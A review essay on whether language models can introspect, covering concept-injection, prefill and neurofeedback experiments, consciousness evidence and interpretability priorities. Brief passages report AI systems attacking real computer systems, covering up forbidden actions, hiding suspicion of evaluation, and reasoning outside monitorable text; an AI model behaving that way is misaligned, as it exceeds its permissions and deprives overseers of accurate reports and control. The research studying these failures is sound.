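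Post-training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues ablated the direction associated with refusing requests and tested Gemma at a lower injection strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma both detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

Removing refusal may have lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection without changing its sensitivity to one. If the strength of the internal signal follows a bell curve across trials, detecting 63.8% of injections with 7.3% false positives takes the same sensitivity as detecting 10.8% with about 0.1%, a false-positive rate that would be hard to distinguish from zero.

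### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect an injection but misidentify the concept, as expected if detection and identification are separate. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, the detection rate at the best layer was 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama, but neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither claimed a detection in the 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

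Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. The models' mistakes tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes should have resembled the injected concept instead.

Other manipulations also affected identification more than detection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it almost as often but named the right concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came later, after up to about 43 words on average, as if the continuing injection had gradually steered the model towards the word.

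Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has affected them and then invent a plausible explanation of what it was. Because the comparison is about how the process is organised, it is more informative than a similar success rate would be.

Their control questions were harder than Lindsey's. At one promising setting, injections made Qwen say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so the controls don't explain all of the effect. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

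The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no detections in 400 trials on the same Llama model. Its checks covered layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate at layer 30 and the lowest at layer 70, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to. The post suggests that the ability may depend on Anthropic's own post-training, but the Gemma and Qwen results are evidence against that.

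### Uncertainty and a bias towards "yes"

Lindsey's control measured how often the model actually said "yes", which can conceal a large change. If $d$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the model must choose between them, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Suppose an injection adds 4 to $d$ on every question. If $d$ starts at −10, as it might for an absurd question, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25% and the answer is still "no". If $d$ starts at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 88%. The injection shifts $d$ by the same amount on both questions but changes only the second answer.

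The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* therefore compares the change in $d$ itself across 14 open models. On average, injections changed $d$ no more for the question about injected thoughts than for questions such as whether the Earth is flat, though the difference ranged from about −2.8 to +4.1 across individual models. The post argues that an injection makes a model less certain, so $d$ moves towards zero whatever the question. If so, answers that had been a confident "yes" should move towards "no", and they often did, though several models broke the pattern.

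Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because moving $d$ towards zero can never raise the probability of "yes" above 50%. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, Gemma detected some concepts far more often than that, including "trees" in 97% of trials.

The post also describes a test in which the question names one concept, such as oceans, while the injection contains another, such as masquerades. None of the models answered "yes" significantly more often when the two matched. Both the uncertainty hypothesis and Lederman and Mahowald's account predict this result. On their account, a model that detects an anomaly without identifying its content would respond to matched and mismatched injections alike.

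For one small model, there is very strong evidence that injection causes a general bias towards answering "yes". In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The shift towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts correlated at $r = 0.999$ with the shift on factual questions whose answer is no, and subtracting one shift from the other left nothing. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) had already examined whether a shift in this model's outputs could explain its apparent introspection.

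A comment on the post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposed injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one, so that a bias towards answering "yes" would not help. Hahami and colleagues used this test and found that, at its best setting, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right sentence about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The 3-billion-parameter Llama reached about 65%, and the 1-billion-parameter one did no better than chance.

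The same 8-billion-parameter model therefore fails the yes-or-no test but passes this one. Passing shows that it can use information that isn't in the text. But an attention head that attends to unusual activations could pick out the altered sentence by comparing it with the others, and such a head might exist because it helps with ordinary reading.

### Signals that fade before the output

A model might also detect an injection internally and still deny it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through the keys and values it had stored for the earlier text. This also avoids a problem that one of them raised in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, where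 the injection continued while the model answered and could have made the answer noisier.

The table gives the average probability of "yes" when the prompt accurately described the experiment.

| Extra information in the prompt | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| An explanation of how a model could access its earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The explanation, which included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, greatly increased sensitivity and raised false positives by only 0.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length had little effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two larger models. Gates like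 the ones in Gemma might cause this drop, but researchers have not yet tested this.

When shown a shuffled list of nine concepts, the model also chose numbers that carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, up from 0.61 bits without the explanation. This is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options down to four or five; a perfect score would be 3.17 bits. The result does not necessarily contradict the idea that detection is blind to content, because a trace of "death" in the stored keys and values could make the number for "death" more likely even if the model never detects the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

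The results also depend heavily on wording. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed salient worked well even without an explanation, though a model could answer that question from the concept alone. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation reduced accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen's answers to some ordinary questions that confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted by up to 26 points. The jump to 39.9% is good evidence that a plain question can underestimate what a model detects, but it doesn't reliably show how much other models would gain from the same prompt.

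### Strange thoughts and strange prompts

None of these experiments tests whether a model treats a change in its activations differently from an odd passage of text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and should relate everything to it. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected real injections with few false positives, but Llama also reported an injected thought on many of the odd-prompt trials. The researchers then added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 72B, which had hardly reported anything in the simpler test, could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injection.

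The wording and order of the choices also influenced the answers, so confusion about the categories may explain some of the failure. Researchers outside Anthropic also can't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. The failure is still a serious problem for the claim that open models monitor their own states, because the odd instructions were plainly visible in the prompt.

Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed would not have demonstrated introspection in the strong sense. A model uses its own activations to judge whether a film review is positive, because it has nothing else to use, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a second process that takes the first process as its input and can fail independently of it, as when someone answers correctly but wrongly doubts the answer.

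The circuit in Gemma is the closest candidate so far, but it may have developed to detect surprises in text, since some of the features that suppress its gates normally respond to interjections and abrupt turns in informal writing. Researchers could settle this by recording the gates while the model reads Singh and colleagues' odd prompts. If those prompts also suppress the gates, the circuit detects anomalies of any kind.

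### Training models to detect injections

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and correct naming by 54.7, with no false positives. Because the vector was the same on every trial, the information about which trials contained an injection must have come from the rest of the network. This is strong evidence that the vector drew on an existing ability.

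Retraining the weights produces larger changes that are harder to interpret. Hahami and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama to say which of ten sentences contained an injection, and its average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. They report that the skill transferred to judging which of two injections was stronger, but average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The model did reach 100% at its best setting. According to Macar and colleagues, a model trained by Rivera and Africa detected new concepts 95.5% of the time and named them correctly 71.2% of the time, with no false positives, but the training also weakened the model's refusals.

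Such results show that information about an injection can reach the output and that a model can learn to use it. They don't show that the model used it before training, since training may have created a new mechanism. They also don't show that the model would report states that arise in normal use. A simple test would be to ask a trained model, with no injection, to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits, then remove the instruction from its context and see whether it still reports the fruit.

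### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to control it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, by Ji-An and others, adapted this method for language models. The researchers chose a direction in a model's activations, measured how far each sentence in a set moved the activations along it, and sorted the sentences into two groups by the result. They then showed the model some sentences labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B labelled the new sentences with accuracy well above chance, and the researchers took this as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

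Many of the sentences described everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her, and one of the directions came from a probe for whether the act was wrong. The model could therefore have labelled the sentences correctly from the acts described, without using its activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which produced an equally real but meaningless direction. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

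Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions along which activations varied most, chosen without moral labels. A probe given only the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted the groups for these directions about as well as the model did. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a later experiment, in which models had to identify which of two conflicting beliefs was dominant in their activations. On Gemma, a probe given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored up to 57%, compared with 48% for the model itself.

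These controls use the same logic as Hewitt and Liang's random tags, and they undercut most of the neurofeedback evidence for self-monitoring. They don't prove that models lack self-monitoring, because a model might be able to monitor directions it uses and still fail on an arbitrary one that plays no part in its processing.

### Words the model did not choose

Developers and users can write part of an assistant's reply themselves, which researchers call prefilling. If a model can recognise words it did not generate, it may do so by comparing them with what it was about to generate. Lindsey tested this by asking a model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replacing its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

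Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting after the answer had no similar effect, so the model's judgment of whether it intended a word seems to depend on its earlier activations. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

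This is the most natural of Lindsey's experiments, because the question is about an ordinary reply and doesn't mention injected thoughts. But the injection may simply have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable answer when the model reconsidered it. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence accurately, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

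*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without injecting concepts. The researchers found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 said the text was not its own in 9–35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted, and never said this of text it had written. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

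Models often returned to their original preference without identifying the text as foreign. Across models, the two behaviors were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.08$). An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether it returned to its original preference.

In longer and more realistic tasks, the models' answers could depend on trivial cues. Opus 4.5 denied that 88% of transcripts in which an assistant had begun to do something seriously wrong were its own, but Wang and colleagues had no real examples of such behaviour from Opus to compare them with. In another set of transcripts, their software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers considerably. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim programming work as their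 own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 denied producing even most of its own successful work. An outside reader could use any of these cues, so they are not evidence that the models remembered what they had intended to write.

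## Arguments for and against studying these structures systematically

Most of the experiments described so far each looked for one capacity in a few models. A systematic programme would test many candidate structures by the same standards, in many models and at different stages of training, and would record failures as well as successes. Some researchers think psychology should supply the list of capacities to look for. Others think psychological terms mislead from the start, or that the effort would do more good elsewhere.

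### Predictions from psychology

Psychologists have long inferred hidden processes from behaviour, and Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues propose applying their methods to language models in *Machine Psychology* (2023). They put little trust in questionnaires, because a model's answers about its personality or morals change with the prompt. They prefer experiments with a definite hypothesis that predicts one behaviour if the model has a certain representation or ability and another if it doesn't. Such experiments need controls to rule out other reasons for the predicted behaviour. A model that fails may still have the ability, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get a sum wrong.

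These experiments require no access to a model's activations, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose internals are private. Psychological theories can also guide work on the internals. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* turned the properties that global workspace theory attributes to conscious thoughts into tests for Claude. The experiment in which Claude had to avoid naming France came from research on people, and someone who had only studied the network's weights would probably not have thought of it.

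A theory of human behaviour can suggest a good experiment even if it is not true of the network. It may also fit one generation of models and not the next. Hagendorff and colleagues report that earlier language models often made the same errors of judgement as people, but these errors had largely disappeared in the models of 2024. The newer models may have reasoned better, or the test questions may have appeared in their training text. Psychology is most useful when it predicts something that a simpler account does not. For example, the memory model CMR predicted that recall would spread over neighbouring words, which was worth testing even though most of the language models did not show it.

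### What the text leaves out

Developers monitor models largely by reading their output, including any reasoning written before an answer, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

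Studying internal representations can reveal some of what a model's outputs leave out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations into sentences, they found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated but did not say so. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents that could read the translated activations beat the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

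In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the more ambitious goal of recovering a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Many current methods find concepts, but a concept alone is not a belief or a goal. If "Paris" and "France" are both active, the model might take Paris to be in France, doubt it, or be preparing to deny it. His ideal is "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system. Chalmers does not require these attitudes to be beliefs and desires in the full human sense.

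Many safety purposes don't require a complete log of a system's thoughts or a psychological account of its states. A probe that detects an agent covering up a forbidden action is useful whether or not the underlying state resembles guilt or intention. A complete log would also be hard to check. To test an entry recording the belief that a user is lying, researchers would have to change something that should alter that belief and see whether the entry changed. They could do this for one belief at a time, but not for everything a system might believe. The main advantage of a log over separate probes is that it could reveal something nobody had thought to build a probe for.

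### Experiments that brains do not allow

Researchers can run experiments on neural networks that neuroscientists cannot run on people. They routinely rerun a network on the same input, remove parts of it and restore them, or retrain it from scratch with a slightly different design. For example, Olsson and colleagues retrained small transformers with a changed architecture to test whether induction heads were responsible for in-context learning. Researchers could similarly train a model on text without emotional passages to see whether a direction for valence still forms.

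But complete access does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording could record and disable every transistor in their chip, and the standard methods of neuroscience still gave them misleading results. Access to the most capable networks is also limited. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) that outsiders cannot inspect the latest models closely, and that findings about last year's open models may not apply to this year's. A catalogue of one generation of models could be out of date before anyone finished it. It would stay useful longer if researchers published the tests in a form that others could rerun, as they have begun to do with the J-lens.

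### Evidence about consciousness and welfare

Developers would have reason to treat a language model differently if it could suffer, but its self-reports are poor evidence of whether it can, since it has learned from people's descriptions of their own experiences. Even the more careful tests of self-report leave much unclear. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and judged the results "fairly messy", because much of what looked like introspection could have other explanations.

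The Digital Consciousness Model is an attempt to use a wider range of evidence. It combines 13 views of consciousness, from scientific theories to the informal idea that something is conscious if it seems like a person in conversation. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as separate representations of itself and others. These estimates change the probability that the system has each of 20 broader features, which in turn changes the probability that it is conscious on each view. The final figure is an average that gives more weight to the views experts find more plausible.

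On this method, the evidence counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. It counts much more strongly against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly supports it in chickens. Several of the indicators concern internal structure, so a well-tested catalogue of these structures could replace some of the guesswork in the experts' estimates.

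Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical:

- what a system does;
- how it processes information;
- its intrinsic causal structure;
- its organisation as a living organism;
- its relationship with its environment.

Some calculations give more weight to evidence about fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence. On that weighting, a finding about a model's internals should change an estimate more than an emotionally moving conversation with it does.

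Better evidence may still not bring people much closer to agreement. Suppose that the evidence gives a system a 60% chance of being conscious if information processing is what matters, and a 1% chance if something else does. Someone who is 90% confident that information processing is what matters should arrive at

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.54,$$

while someone who is only 5% confident should arrive at about 0.04. In illustrative assessments of current language models, Chandaria and colleagues obtained figures from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn against treating this as an established range for the probability of consciousness. No discovery about the J-space will persuade someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body. Functional evidence matters to everyone else, and mistakes in either direction could be costly. Developers might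 mistreat a conscious system, or they might give up intrusive safety tests to protect a system that feels nothing.

### Borrowed names

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND has stated what it is supposed to do, and can easily forget that nobody has shown it does so. McDermott suggested naming it something like G0034 and seeing whether its workings alone would convince anyone that it understood anything. His examples included the General Problem Solver, whose name had caused far more excitement than a plain description of its search method would have.

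*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces the habit of thinking about AI in human terms to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by whether they could converse like people, and to the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. It also cites Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who has called for more precise terms and new metaphors.

A label such as G0034 also has a drawback, because it gives researchers no ideas for experiments. Interpretability researchers already have a reasonable compromise in names that describe an operation. For example, anyone can check on a page of text whether a component fits the name "previous-token head". Researchers can then treat a psychological name as a hypothesis about the component, and keep or drop it after testing. "J-space" and "global workspace" work this way. The J-space has a mathematical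 definition, and one can accept that definition while doubting, as Butlin and colleagues do, that the J-space is a full workspace. "Emotion vector" is riskier because it combines the description and the hypothesis in one name. It refers to a direction that researchers derived from stories, but readers may take it to mean that the model has the emotion.

### From performance to structure

Da Pelo and colleagues object to Centaur on the grounds that different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour, and they extend this objection to comparisons with the brain. Centaur's developers had reported that its internal representations became more like human brain activity after training on people's choices, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models without that training. A model and a person may show similar patterns simply because they are responding to the same task.

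This objection is strong against inferring mechanisms from behaviour or from correlations with brain scans, but weaker against experiments that change a network's internals, since those can rule out some of the competing organisations. Da Pelo and colleagues also do not demand an exact copy of the human mechanism. They cite a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A useful model has to leave things out, so the task is to choose a level of description and hold the model to the constraints at that level. A catalogue could meet this demand by stating the level at which each analogy holds, as Marr's distinction requires.

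### The grid-cell dispute

Researchers can also build into a network the structure they later find in it. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, neurons that help rats and other mammals keep track of where they are. A grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches one of the evenly spaced points of a triangular lattice across the floor. A place cell, by contrast, often fires in only one part of a small enclosure.

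In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track a simulated rat. From the rat's speed and changes of direction, the network had to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal where the head is pointing. It was not trained to produce grid-like activity, but about a quarter of the units in one layer developed it. The researchers then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent took shortcuts when new routes opened, and silencing its most grid-like units impaired its performance more than silencing random ones. Banino and colleagues took these results as support for the theory that grid cells let animals calculate a direct route to a goal.

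Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on versions of the tracking task. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. Whether they did depended heavily on how the researchers encoded position in the training target. Grid cells rarely appeared when the network had to output coordinates, or the activity of place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. They appeared when each simulated place cell had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, but only within a narrow range of settings.

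A theory that Sorscher, Mel and colleagues published in 2019 explains why the surround matters. To predict the place cells efficiently, the network should represent the spatial waves that contribute most to their activity. If the centre has width $\sigma$, the surround has width $2\sigma$, and the two balance, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ is

$$\hat{p}(k) = e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2 k^2}.$$

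This is zero at $k=0$ and largest at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$, which corresponds to a wavelength of about $6.5\sigma$, or 65 cm for a centre 10 cm wide. If the units' activity cannot be negative, the best solution adds three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, and their peaks form a triangular lattice. Without the surround, only the first term remains, and it is largest at $k=0$, so no spacing stands out. The researchers therefore set the size of the grid when they chose the width of the centre.

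Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells appeared reliably where their theory predicted them and not elsewhere. The share of networks with grid cells depends on which settings researchers try, so a low share does not show that the result is fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested two of the theory's assumptions against recordings of real place cells, in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), and found that neither was likely to hold. They also obtained grid cells of several sizes from networks with no place-cell targets, but only by designing a training objective around the properties of a good spatial code.

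Both sides therefore accept that learning to track position is not enough to produce grid cells. If real place cells do not meet the theory's assumptions, rats and the trained networks probably developed grid cells for different reasons, and studying the networks explains little about why rats have them.

This problem affects language models less in one respect, because nobody adjusted next-token prediction until a J-space appeared. But researchers still choose how to search. The J-lens picks out directions that influence what a model says, and the emotion vectors came from stories that Claude was asked to write. Researchers also choose which layers and steering strengths to report. They can fix these choices in advance, compare their results with those from random networks, and publish the settings that failed. A systematic programme is better placed than isolated studies to collect such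 failures, which were the most informative part of Schaeffer's work on 11,000 networks.

### Capacities without the human mechanism

Too much caution about describing models in human terms leads to a different error. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of it. Auxiliary oversight is overlooking an incidental obstacle that keeps a model from performing as well as it can. Mechanistic chauvinism is refusing to count a model's strategy as genuine competence merely because it differs from the human one.

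The experiments on injected concepts may be an example of the first. Someone who had asked Qwen only the plain question, without the explanation that made it report injections far more often, would have concluded that it detected nothing. It might be mechanistic chauvinism to deny that a transformer can keep an intermediate result available on the grounds that it lacks the recurrent loops that sustain working memory in the brain.

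Some objections about mechanism are not chauvinistic, though. The absence of loops is evidence against the claim that a model has a global workspace like the brain's, but it is irrelevant to whether the model can hold "spider" in mind while it works out the number of legs. On the five tests, a failure of organisation should therefore count against a model's likeness to people but not against its having the capacity.

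Explaining failures by auxiliary obstacles requires similar care, because any failure could be blamed on the prompt. To test such an explanation, researchers should identify the obstacle in advance, remove it, and check that performance improves more than it does after an irrelevant change. The Qwen experiment used unrelated text as this kind of control.

### Human categories or the network's own

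Cataloguing these structures under terms from human psychology, such as memory and emotion, makes models easy to compare, because researchers can look for the same capacity in each. But psychologists dispute many of those terms, including emotion. Goldenberg and Gross, for example, object to a fixed vector for fear. The terms also leave out structures with no obvious human counterpart, such as function-vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates.

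After months of studying individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* for starting from the parts of the network instead. Many researchers had given up on neurons because some seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

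Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that most of the apparent muddle came from flawed architectures and weak tools. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units, about 90% of the units examined had one main function. Roughly 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Many of the odd combinations could be traced to how the neuron developed during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Such a neuron would not fit into a catalogue with psychological headings, and a list of concepts drawn up in advance would probably miss what connects its responses.

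Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Describing a neuron in words also reintroduces human judgement, and the description shows little about how the network uses the neuron until researchers intervene on it. A list of neurons, however accurate, does not explain a capacity that depends on many parts working together. The induction circuit, for example, needs heads in two layers, and describing them separately would not reveal that the model can continue a repeated passage.

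Researchers can start from a network's components or from psychology, and each approach can correct the other. Starting from components, they could catalogue each one by what it does, look for circuits among them, and only then test whether any circuit fits a psychological description. Components that fit none would stay in the catalogue under their own names. Starting from psychology makes more sense for something like the J-space, because no single component contains it and researchers might not have recognised it without a theory of what to look for.

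### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team produced much of the evidence about the J-space, emotion vectors and injected concepts. Its main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

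These decisions make it less likely that efforts to explain whole networks will also produce a systematic catalogue. Researchers who choose projects for their immediate use will probably study deception and suspicion of being tested long before they study the recall of word lists. Coverage will also be uneven across models, because each company has the most reason to study its own. If Cammarata's results hold up, they would strengthen the case for returning to the larger project, which researchers outside the big companies can pursue on open models.

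The new priorities still leave room for psychological questions. The team plans to continue basic research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction, and its safety work raises such questions too. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator may have to decide whether a model knew it was breaking a rule, or whether something like desperation contributed. If researchers had tested terms like "knew" and "desperation" on the same model before the incident, the investigator would have a better basis for an answer than a description chosen afterwards.
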